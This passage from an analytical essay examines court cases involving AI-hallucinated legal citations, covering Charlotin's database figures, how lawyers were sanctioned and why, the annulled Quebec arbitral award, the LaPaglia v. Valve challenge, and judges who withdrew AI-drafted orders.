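In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. That May it held 116 cases from 12 countries, 20 of them from that month. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 on 29 December. The total was 2,184 on 10 October 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest figure, 2,334 on 23 November.

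About 940 of those decisions date from before 2026. The rest break down by quarter as 462, 435, 376 and, so far, 117.

Just over two-thirds of the cases are American, partly because American court records are easier to search. Vaquill AI downloaded the whole list on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, and the remaining 20 or so mostly involved expert witnesses, judges and prosecutors. The entries for lawyers grew quickly:

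| Year of decision | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

Britain has far fewer cases than the United States but a similar mix of people responsible. The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had counted 100 by October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee also includes suspected and disputed cases, so the British and American figures are not strictly comparable.

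Charlotin's total counts court decisions, though newspapers sometimes misreport it as a number of sanctions. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Many of the decisions end in a warning or no action. In *Gharavi v. Google*, for example, a lawyer cited a Wisconsin case that did not exist, and the judge refused to impose sanctions because the lawyer had relied in good faith on Bloomberg Law, a respected research service.

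### How far penalties rose

Vaquill AI found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000, less than the lawyers in *Mata* had to pay. The typical penalty has therefore stayed small, though the largest have grown a great deal.

*Whiting v. City of Athens* shows what can lead to sanctions at the upper end of the range. The case arose from a dispute at a Tennessee city's fireworks show in 2022. Two lawyers for the plaintiff, Glenn Whiting, filed appeal briefs with more than two dozen citations that were fake or misrepresented the source. Some of the cited cases did not exist, and the lawyers cited others for points "that they did not even discuss" (Bush, 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered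 to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees*, 2026).

The appeals court ordered the lawyers to explain themselves. They refused to answer the substance of the order and accused the court of harassment, according to the law firm Reminger. In March 2026 the court fined each of them $15,000 and made them pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal, plus double costs. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the judges never expressly found that AI was to blame. That finding was unnecessary because they held that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, whatever its source. This rule comes close to penalizing the skipped check itself, although the court would probably not have investigated if the citations had been sound.

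The largest sum in the database for an American lawyer is $110,204.38, from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in Oregon, which appears to be the record penalty that Fortune reported. The total combines orders from December 2025 and March 2026. Like many of the larger figures, it may include the other side's legal fees, which depend on how much work the fake citations caused. After the problem came to light, someone deleted the fake cases from the brief but left in the statements of law they were supposed to support. The judge called this a coverup and did not accept it as a correction.

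Courts have also imposed non-monetary penalties. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the federal appeals court in California fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In *Ibach v. Stewart*, the court dismissed the appeal. A dismissal may frighten a lawyer more than a fine because the client may sue, but the client loses the case.

Lawyers who never used the AI system can get into trouble too. *Hill v. Workday* involved a supervising partner who had not read the brief. By June 2026 more judges were losing patience with such colleagues, according to an ABA Journal report that Currier quotes, but judges don't always punish them. In November a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel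 Spared*. The third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway. This leniency seems fair to the individual, but it slightly weakens lawyers' incentive to get briefs early enough to read them.

Similar conduct can lead to very different results. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which two judges only reminded a lawyer to "exercise care and diligence", while the third wanted sanctions like those the same court had imposed in other recent cases. A lawyer would have trouble estimating the expected penalty from decisions like these.

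A lawyer's conduct after being caught often affects the sanction more than the original carelessness does. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The court in *Lnu* made a similar comment. In *People v. Crabill*, a Colorado lawyer noticed the fake cases before a hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviews 23 cases and reports that judges often noted that the simplest way to avoid or reduce a sanction was to admit using AI.

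Courts have good reasons to reward honesty, since an early admission saves everyone work. But rewarding it means that much of a large penalty is for the cover-up, and a lawyer who skips the check and plans to apologise if caught can expect a penalty closer to the median. With the figures from the deterrence example (a 10% error rate, a 65% chance of a penalty and a $300 check), a $3,000 penalty makes the expected cost of an unchecked draft $195, so the check would not be worthwhile based on the penalty alone. Embarrassment and lost clients could easily make it worthwhile.

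### Why lawyers said they did not check

Schwartz told the court in *Mata* that he had not realised ChatGPT could invent cases. That was believable in early 2023 but becomes less believable with every news story about invented cases. Lawyers have since given other explanations.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites three federal cases in which lawyers said they had no time to check AI output. Others trusted a product made for lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, counsel admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, and the court replied that the risk remains even when a trusted company supplies the tool. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote the filings had copied legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

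A lawyer in Kentucky apparently began by finding relevant cases himself. He then entered them into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The resulting filing cited three invented cases and misrepresented two others. He may understandably have thought the checking was already done, since he had found the original cases himself.

Some explanations were attempts to avoid blame. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the defendant said the nonexistent cases were citation or formatting errors. All of these accounts are poor evidence of how often each cause occurs, because they come from people facing punishment. Where a court requires bad faith before it imposes sanctions, a lawyer has an incentive to plead an honest mistake.

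If they are roughly true, though, a bigger fine would change the habits of lawyers who are short of time more than those of lawyers who believe that a Westlaw product cannot invent a case. Lawyers who believe that may benefit from news of a case like *Farris* mainly by learning of the risk.

### Filings nobody counts

It is tempting to conclude from the growth in cases that deterrence failed. Liu and colleagues treat it as evidence against the prediction that well-publicised sanctions would make people careful, and they quote a court that said "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But the number of decisions also depends on how much people use AI and how many errors get caught:

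decisions = AI-assisted filings × share with an unchecked error × chance that a court catches the error and writes about it.

Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted documents in one year, and courts write about fake citations in 100 of them. A few years later there are ten times as many AI-assisted filings and five times as many decisions. The problem looks five times worse, but the rate has halved, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The true error rate could still be almost anything, because it depends on how good courts have become at catching errors. (All these numbers are invented.)

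| | First year | Later, same detection | Later, detection twice as good | Later, detection half as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Decisions about errors | 100 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that an error leads to a decision | 10% | 10% | 20% | 5% |
| Filings with an error | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 1% |

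Nobody knows how many court filings are AI-assisted, but a few studies give an idea. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that this was the first attempt to measure AI use in state trial courts, and that AI detectors work poorly on legal boilerplate. Hicks reports that 96% of summer associates, the students who work at law firms between academic years, said in a 2026 survey that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The share of users grew by only a fifth, but the amount of use may have grown more, since someone who used AI once a month in 2025 may now use it every day.

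Growth in AI use cannot easily explain the whole increase in decisions since 2024. American decisions involving lawyers rose 26-fold, from 14 in 2024 to 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. If lawyers filed about the same number of documents in both years, AI-assisted filings could have grown that much only if they made up fewer than 4% of filings in 2024. Growth in AI use could more easily explain the increase from 2025 to 2026. The 2026 figure amounts to about 460 decisions a year, a little over twice the 2025 total, and AI-assisted filings might well have doubled.

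AI-assisted documents may also contain more citations, and so more opportunities for error. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of federal complaints by people without lawyers, counted citations in complaints not written on a standard form. Since ChatGPT's release, the ones that appeared to be AI-written had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. Even if each citation were as reliable as before, having a third more of them would make a complaint more likely to include a fake.

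### Detection and better AI systems

The 14 decisions from 2024 are probably an undercount. Charlotin started the database later and had to find them retrospectively, and far fewer judges and opposing lawyers were looking for fake citations in 2024. Some now run software on every brief. Charlotin sells an automated checker, which identified at least two hallucinations in a Kansas case where the court had not settled whether the filing was accurate.

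Detection can also get worse. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how legal databases represent authorities that do not exist. A change in the databases' wording can break the alerts researchers use to find new cases. Judges might also tire of the subject and deal with a fake citation in half a sentence. Such a decision would not meet Charlotin's test of more than a passing reference, so the count would fall even if lawyers' habits had not changed.

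The recent decline may partly reflect delays in adding decisions to the database. On 29 December 2025 it held 712 decisions, but it now holds about 940 from before 2026, so almost a quarter of those were added after that date. The database lists 86 fewer decisions for the third quarter of 2026 than for the first, and late additions could close much of that gap. Decisions also lag behind the conduct. The Delaware lawyers filed their brief in 2025 and received their sanctions in November 2026, so this year's figures partly reflect how carefully lawyers worked last year.

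If the decline is real, sanctions are only one possible cause. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. But Liu and colleagues had found that invented citations became more common in ChatGPT models after mid-2024. They asked eight generations of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then checked more than 8,000 citations. The oldest models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These results help explain why cases kept multiplying in 2025. Charlotin could still be right about 2026, because GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025 and lawyers now have much stronger systems.

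The kind of error is also changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, reports that the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed in February 2026 that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law. Demir found that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database involved someone citing a real authority for something it does not support.

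Sanctions might have contributed to this shift if lawyers responded as the deterrence model predicts, by looking up case names without reading the cases. Fake cases would then become rarer, while misread ones would stay as common or become more common. AI developers could produce the same pattern by connecting their systems to a database of real cases, without anyone taking more care. In Demir's test, six language models had to pick the holding (the legal ruling) for which a court had cited a case. When the right holding was missing, they still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time, even though they could answer that none was right. Most were small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the strongest models would probably do better.

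### Lawyers caught more than once

How people behave after they are caught is a more direct test, because they can no longer claim not to know the risk. Some keep citing fake cases. In the New York foreclosure appeal, the first brief cited six cases that did not exist, and the opposing lawyer noticed. The defendant's later papers, including the reply brief that admitted "a serious error", contained more, bringing the total to 23. In June 2026, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected one that contained more (Masnick, *ai hallucinations*).

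The threat of a penalty in these cases was about as immediate as it can be, and the lawyers still did not check properly. Perhaps they asked the same AI system to fix its own mistakes, as many of the programmers in the hidden-fault experiment did. If so, they made some effort, but not a useful kind.

Stories like these attract attention because they are unusual, while a lawyer who was fined once and has checked every citation since does not make the news. Charlotin's database marks some entries with a "(2)", which seems to mean a second episode in the same case. A January 2026 copy of the database, which then held 912 decisions, shows two of these within a single week, both involving people without lawyers. To measure the reoffending rate, someone would have to follow every sanctioned lawyer for a year or two and check their later filings, including those nobody objected to.

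### Two readings of the record

Someone who thinks sanctions don't work can point out that lawyers kept making the same mistake for three years after *Mata*, even though its $5,000 penalty was very well known. The courts say that mild penalties failed. The most common penalties are still smaller than the one in *Mata*, and most American lawyers in the database have no recorded payment. Liu and colleagues also call sanctions reactive and unevenly applied.

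On the other hand, the threat of sanctions may be deterring many lawyers from filing unchecked AI output. If more than a third of new lawsuits in two large counties involve AI, then 587 American decisions about lawyers in over three years is a small number, and without the threat there might have been ten times as many. Charlotin, who has looked at more of these cases than almost anyone, does not think "there are that many cases, all things considered". Lawyers also seem to do better than people who represent themselves, who account for 59% of the American entries although most parties in federal civil cases have a lawyer. But lawyers have legal training and paid databases as well as a licence to lose, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from fear of sanctions.

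The evidence fits either reading, and both could be partly true. Sanctions may have persuaded most lawyers to look up their citations but had little effect on the overworked or overconfident minority who end up in the database.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful missing figure is the error rate in ordinary filings, including those nobody challenged. Researchers could estimate it by randomly sampling court filings from each year and looking up every citation. If 1% of filings had a fake citation in one year and 0.5% in another, researchers would need about 4,700 filings from each year to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Software could check the filings first, but a person would have to confirm each error it flagged. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested caught 84% of the errors planted in legal briefs, but the reported scores imply that nearly six in ten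 of its flags were false. The same system also found citation mistakes in briefs written before ChatGPT, so the sample should include filings from that period.

A falling error rate would still not show that sanctions caused the fall. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that since *Mata*, courts have issued orders about AI, bar associations have published ethics opinions, and lawyers have taken courses on it. Every American lawyer could also read about *Mata* in the same week, so there is no group that missed the news to compare with the rest.

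Differences between judges offer a way around this problem. Many federal courts assign cases to judges largely at random, and some judges fine lawyers for conduct that earns only a warning from others. Researchers could therefore use the method of the Norwegian sentencing study and compare lawyers whose fake citations came before a strict judge with those whose citations came before a lenient one. If the first group's later briefs had fewer errors, the sanction would be the likely reason. To find out whether those lawyers had become more diligent or had stopped using AI, researchers would also need to know how the lawyers prepared their briefs, perhaps from the search histories that commercial legal databases keep.

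Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises a more modest proposal from Oliver Roberts, which would require courts to report every AI-related sanction to the office that administers the federal courts. This would replace Charlotin's searches and tips with a complete count of sanctions. It would not count AI-assisted filings that drew no sanction, so the share of AI-assisted filings that lead to sanctions would remain unknown.

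## Judges and arbitrators whose AI-assisted decisions were challenged

A judge can fine a lawyer whose brief contains fake citations, but when a decision contains them, the losing party usually cannot ask for a fine and has to challenge the decision instead. In April 2026 a Canadian court annulled an arbitral award for this reason. The law firm Mayer Brown describes it as the first publicly reported case of its kind in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

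### An annulled award in Quebec

The judgment is *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), by Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court. A company that houses adults in care claimed about CAD 1,225,000 from a public health authority for 2019 to 2022, when it had places available but no residents and received no payment. ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, had negotiated a national agreement that gave its members 90 days to send written notice of a dispute. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ sent the notice in August 2024. The two sides chose an arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, from the agreement's list of ten. In July 2025 he held a half-day hearing on the 90-day deadline, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim.

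Jeanniot reasoned that parties who negotiate on equal terms can agree to a strict deadline. To support this, he cited an article by the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, three Quebec court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitral award was fictitious. A real decision with a similar number concerned a deadline in the labour code, not one in a contract. Jeanniot cited no other authorities for his own reasoning. The other case references in his award were in summaries of the parties' arguments.

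ARIHQ and the company applied for annulment in early November, just inside the three-month limit. They argued first that the award was contrary to public policy, because Quebec law forbids contracts to change the three-year period for bringing a claim. Sheehan rejected this because Quebec courts cannot reconsider the merits of an arbitration, and even a mistake about a public-policy rule does not justify annulment unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. Sheehan also cited a real precedent that supported roughly the same conclusion as the fake ones: the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a contract that required notice of a claim within 120 days.

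The second argument, that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure, succeeded. The code of civil procedure does not mention AI, but Sheehan reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to that person's own decision. Writing the reasons is part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. Arbitrators may use research assistants and reliable AI tools, as long as they remain responsible for the reasoning. The health authority objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use, but Sheehan held that the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, was enough. Because every legal authority cited was fake, he concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his decision-making power and given up his role of reviewing the result.

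Even a significant breach of procedure does not automatically cancel an award. The court must weigh the nature of the breach in the context of the arbitration, decide whether it undermines the integrity of the proceedings, and assess how far it affected the award. An award might therefore stand if the arbitrator made only minimal use of AI or used it on a less important issue. In this case the fake authorities were central to the reasoning, and Sheehan thought they could damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally.

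Sheehan's least secure finding is that the breach probably had a significant impact on the award. Sheehan reasoned that a party could reasonably think a closer check would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. But a closer check might also have found the 120-day case and made him more confident. Another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue in a separate dispute, so a new hearing could reach either conclusion.

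According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked the authorities and said he had trusted the service in good faith. His explanation does not appear in the judgment.

If that is right, "delegated" is a strong word for what he did. But several paragraphs of the award describe what the nonexistent decisions supposedly held, so the tool probably supplied some of the argument as well as the footnotes. An arbitrator who collects authorities after reaching a conclusion also misses the benefit that Sheehan saw in writing reasons, because a tool asked for support is unlikely to find the case that would change the arbitrator's mind.

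On either account, the court annulled the award because a check was missing, and it did not find that the answer was wrong. Sheehan observed that a court with wider powers, such as one hearing an ordinary appeal, might uphold a decision despite a breach like this if the decision contained no error. An overseer who answers only for the result can hope that the AI system was right, but a right answer would not have saved Jeanniot's award. The judgment therefore presses arbitrators to be diligent more directly than most appeals do, at least when skipped checks leave such obvious traces.

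### The claim against Valve's arbitrator

The evidence of AI use was much weaker in an American case. John LaPaglia, a customer of the online game shop Steam, claimed that he had overpaid by about $3,267 because Valve, which owns Steam, had an illegal monopoly. An arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

In the *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Xinlin Morrow (2025), asked a federal court to cancel the award, arguing that Saydah had combined the claims without LaPaglia's consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. Saydah issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, a period that included Christmas and New Year, and on the day he was due to leave for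 the Galapagos. During a break in the hearing, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club.

Morrow also pointed to statements in the award that had no citation and, she argued, no basis in the evidence. One was that the gaming platform Roblox had innovated with "horror elements", and others concerned a partnership between Sony and Microsoft and competition for the Chinese market. When a law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, it attributed the paragraph to AI, citing awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation.

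Saydah may well have used AI, but the petition gave a court little basis for telling AI use from haste. Tired people write awkwardly, and an arbitrator in a hurry might improperly add something he remembered from the news. Morrow called the Roblox statement untrue, but Roblox hosts user-made games, some of which are horror games. A chatbot's opinion about who wrote a paragraph is also poor evidence.

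Valve's reply, reproduced on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, in turn accused LaPaglia's side of relying on AI. Another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration over AI-fabricated citations. The petition also attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. The blog traced the words to an editor's note in an old volume of case reports, which a legal AI company had reproduced on its website.

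In *LaPaglia v. Valve Corporation*, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed LaPaglia's petition in December 2025 without deciding the AI question. The Federal Arbitration Act lets people ask for an award to be vacated, but it does not by itself give federal courts the power to hear the request. LaPaglia therefore had to show that the case was between citizens of different states and that more than $75,000 was at stake, but the award he was challenging was for $0. He argued that the court should add the legal fees he might recover at a new hearing, which he estimated at $65,200 or more, to the $9,800.16 he had sought in damages, for a total of at least $75,000.16. The judge held that the Supreme Court had ruled out this approach in 2022, because a court must look only at the petition and not at the dispute behind it.

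By then, according to Valve, a Washington state court had confirmed the award. State courts can hear such challenges, so small claimants still had a remedy after the ruling. But LaPaglia had spent eight months in the wrong court, and many lawyers would charge more to write the petition than the claim was worth.

### Narrow grounds and deference

Under section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, a US court can vacate an award if there was corruption or fraud, if an arbitrator was evidently biased or committed misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or if the arbitrators exceeded their powers. The section does not list carelessness as a ground. The challenger must give notice within three months and carries the burden of proof. A US district court called this review "both limited and highly deferential" and said that, to be vacated, an award must be "completely irrational" or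 show "manifest disregard of the law".

Manifest disregard generally means that the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it. A court could therefore vacate an award if the arbitrator noticed that an AI draft had the law wrong and signed it anyway, but would be less likely to do so if the arbitrator never read the draft closely enough to notice. On this point, the standard gives arbitrators a reason not to read AI drafts closely, which undermines the threat of challenge as a way to encourage diligence.

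The most plausible ground for challenging an award over AI use is that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. Morrow argued that LaPaglia's contract promised a neutral arbitrator who would give written reasons, and that a machine's reasons did not count. She relied on a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because one panel member was an impostor who lacked the required qualifications. Nobody could tell whether he had influenced the result, and the court did not require proof that he had. If judges accepted the comparison, a challenger would have to prove that AI had taken the arbitrator's place, but not that it had changed the outcome. No American court had decided this question when Sarah Reynolds discussed the case in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, and the dismissal did not settle it.

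Courts in other countries could reach Sheehan's result on different legal grounds. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that Quebec's rule closely follows the New York Convention and a model law that many countries have adopted. Most courts, however, require a serious defect or a link between the defect and the result. French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. In England, a challenger must show that there was a serious irregularity and that the tribunal might well have decided differently without it.

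Mayer Brown points out that under English law, a party loses the right to object to something it could have discovered with reasonable diligence during the arbitration. Looking up a case takes minutes, so a party that overlooks its opponent's fake citation may be unable to complain about it later. This gives the opposing party, which is best placed to catch the error, a strong reason to check citations before the award. The rule does not help when the arbitrator introduces the fake case in the final award, because the parties see it too late to object during the arbitration.

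People who challenge officials' decisions face a similar problem of proof. The health authority in Quebec cited two Canadian immigration cases in which applicants had complained that officers used a program called Chinook. The Federal Court had rejected both complaints because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. Sheehan found the comparison unhelpful, since the immigration department describes Chinook as a spreadsheet-based display tool that does not use AI. The department also states that its officers always examine everything an applicant submits. An applicant who suspects that an officer glanced at the screen and clicked "refuse" would find it hard to disprove the department's claim.

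Deference makes some errors much riskier for an arbitrator than others. In an invented example, an annulment costs an arbitrator $200,000 in future work, and an unchecked AI draft has a 5% chance of citing fake authorities and a 5% chance of seriously misreading the evidence. If half of the awards with fake authorities are annulled, the expected loss from not looking up the citations is $5,000, and looking them up takes less than an hour. If only one in 50 of the awards that misread the evidence is annulled, the expected loss from that error is $200, and rereading a 2,000-page transcript takes days. As with lawyers' briefs, only the citation check is financially worthwhile.

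### American judges who signed faulty orders

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained invented material. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued a decision in a securities lawsuit that falsely attributed quotations to the defendants. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued a temporary restraining order in a case brought by a teachers' union. The order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and cited declarations from four people with no connection to the case, according to MeriTalk.

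Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Wingate said the clerk used it "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025). Reuters (2025) reported that both judges said the orders had gone out without their office's usual review. Neals called the release of the draft "human error".

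An appeal was probably little threat in Wingate's case, since a temporary restraining order is short-lived and usually cannot be appealed. In both cases the judges corrected the record themselves after the errors were discovered, before any higher court had to. The parties did not have to pay for an appeal, but they did have to deal with an order that was later withdrawn.

Both judges told the Senate that they had since improved how they review rulings. Neals also adopted a written policy that bars clerks and interns from using generative AI for research or drafting, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judges Say Staff Used ChatGPT, Perplexity in Withdrawn Error-Filled Orders*. These changes concern how rulings are checked, so they are closer to diligence than the Norwegian judges' response to reversal, which concerned which side wins. But the only evidence for them is what the judges told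 a senator who was investigating them. A ban on AI may also prevent fake quotations without making the judge read drafts more closely, and it gives staff who break it a reason to hide what they did.

Publicity seems to have been the main source of pressure on these judges. Federal judges hold office for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and it can remove them only by impeachment. People can file misconduct complaints with the judiciary, which can censure a judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but it dismisses complaints that merely dispute a ruling. A complainant would therefore have to argue that signing an unread order is misconduct and not just a bad decision.

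State judges have made errors because of AI use by lawyers as well as by their own staff. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Judge Watkins of the Georgia Court of Appeals described a trial court order that relied on nonexistent cases in refusing to reopen a divorce. Freed (2025) explains that the husband's lawyer had cited fake cases in opposing the wife's request, and the trial court put two of them in its order. They were discovered only on appeal, where the same lawyer cited more fake cases, including some to support a demand that the wife pay legal fees.

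The appeals court vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed. The trial judge may never have used an AI system, but was still in practice an overseer of one, because somebody had to check its output before it became a court order. Looking up two cases would have been enough of a check. Judges can't always rely on the opposing lawyer to catch such errors.

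In *Payne v. State*, a prosecutor used AI to draft briefs and a proposed order in a murder case without verifying the citations, according to Notice Registry. The Georgia Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. It also vacated the order denying Hannah Payne a new trial and told the trial court to write the replacement itself instead of leaving it to a lawyer. This remedy makes the judge do the work that was skipped the first time. The burden is mild, but it fits the fault better than a fine would, and it does not depend on whether the original ruling was right.

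### Who pays for the second hearing

In all of these cases, most of the burden fell on people who had not written the faulty text. The Quebec claimants won their annulment but must now argue about the 90-day deadline again before anyone considers whether the health authority owes them money. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He also awarded court costs, which are normally paid by the losing side, in this case a health authority that had no part in writing the award. The order did not require Jeanniot to return his fee. In Georgia, the wife had to appeal to get a hearing free of fake law, and Payne has to wait for another ruling on her request for a new trial.

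The parties generally cannot recover these costs by suing the judge or arbitrator. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even careless ones, and arbitrators have similar protection. English law protects arbitrators unless they acted in bad faith. Without immunity, the losing party in every case would have a reason to sue, and a judge might favour whichever side seemed more likely to do so. That would be a more serious version of the bias in Hübert's model, in which a judge who fears reversal favours the party that is better able to appeal.

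Judges then face only the ordinary drawbacks of being reversed, which seem to affect how they rule more clearly than how carefully they work. Fake citations may be more embarrassing than an ordinary reversal, though, because reasonable judges often disagree about the law, but anyone can see that a judge who quoted a nonexistent case did not look it up.

Arbitrators also depend on future appointments, but how much this influences them varies with who appoints them. ARIHQ and the Quebec health authorities repeatedly use the same list of ten arbitrators, so both sides will remember an annulled award. A consumer like LaPaglia may never arbitrate again, while a large company can expect many more cases, so the arbitrator has more reason to worry about the company's opinion. Many awards are also confidential, as LaPaglia's was, which makes it harder for others to learn that an arbitrator was careless.

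An arbitration body could strengthen the deterrent without allowing lawsuits by requiring arbitrators to repay their fee if a court annuls an award because they failed to check AI output. The parties would recover part of what they had lost, and the arbitrator would be penalized even if few people heard about the failure. But if annulments remained as rare as they are now, the expected penalty for a subtle error would still be tiny.

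### The case for keeping review narrow

People often choose arbitration because it ends the dispute, and closer court review of any award that might involve AI could take away that benefit. If a court could reconsider the evidence whenever the loser was unhappy, the parties would pay for an arbitration and then for something close to a trial.

Losing parties would also have a strong incentive to allege AI use whether or not they believed it. Suppose a company owes $1 million under an award that carries no interest. At 5% interest, delaying payment for a year is worth about $50,000 to the company, so a $20,000 challenge that caused that delay would pay for itself even with no chance of success. Courts can reduce this incentive by adding interest and making the loser pay legal fees, but they still have to hear the challenge. An allegation based on a chatbot's opinion costs almost nothing to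 produce but is expensive to answer.

Narrow review might even encourage diligence in arbitrators who care about getting the answer right, because they cannot count on a later court to correct a misread contract, as the judge in Hübert's model can. This reasoning does not hold for arbitrators who care more about finishing quickly.

Courts can defer to arbitrators only so far before the parties suffer. In an earlier case that Sheehan quotes, Quebec's Court of Appeal warned that parties will abandon arbitration if judges overlook it when arbitrators ignore the agreed rules. Sheehan's approach is a reasonable compromise. He leaves the merits alone and asks whether the person the parties chose did the job, which a court can sometimes determine without retrying the case.

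Before an award goes out, when errors are much easier to fix, an arbitration body could look up every citation in the draft, as some law firms and courts now do with briefs. This check would have caught all five of Jeanniot's fake authorities and spared the parties the annulment proceedings, but it would not have shown whether Saydah had read the transcript.

AI can also be used openly in arbitration. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the American Arbitration Association has introduced an AI arbitrator for some cases, in which the parties must consent and a human must review the result. The parties could not then complain that the arbitrator had secretly used AI, but they could still suspect that the human reviewer had approved the AI's draft without reading it. The firm also advises arbitrators to record how they use AI, to protect themselves and to preserve confidence in the proceedings.

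An arbitrator has a selfish reason to hide the use of AI. Saydah's remark about his aviation club ended up in a court filing, and Jeanniot's award was set aside because anyone could look up its fake citations. An arbitrator who lets AI write the reasons, deletes the citations and never mentions using AI leaves the losing party with much less evidence for a challenge.

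## What reviewers can detect when AI use is hidden

The Quebec award was unusually easy to attack because all of the authorities in the arbitrator's own analysis were fake. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI without such an obvious sign. The evidence needed depends on the type of challenge. In an ordinary appeal, an error may be enough. A challenger who argues that the arbitrator delegated the decision also needs evidence of AI use, and one who wants the overseer penalized for carelessness usually needs evidence that nobody checked properly.

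### Errors, AI use and missing checks

A citation to a nonexistent case is good evidence of all three, because people rarely invent whole cases and an overseer who had tried to open the case would have noticed that it didn't exist.

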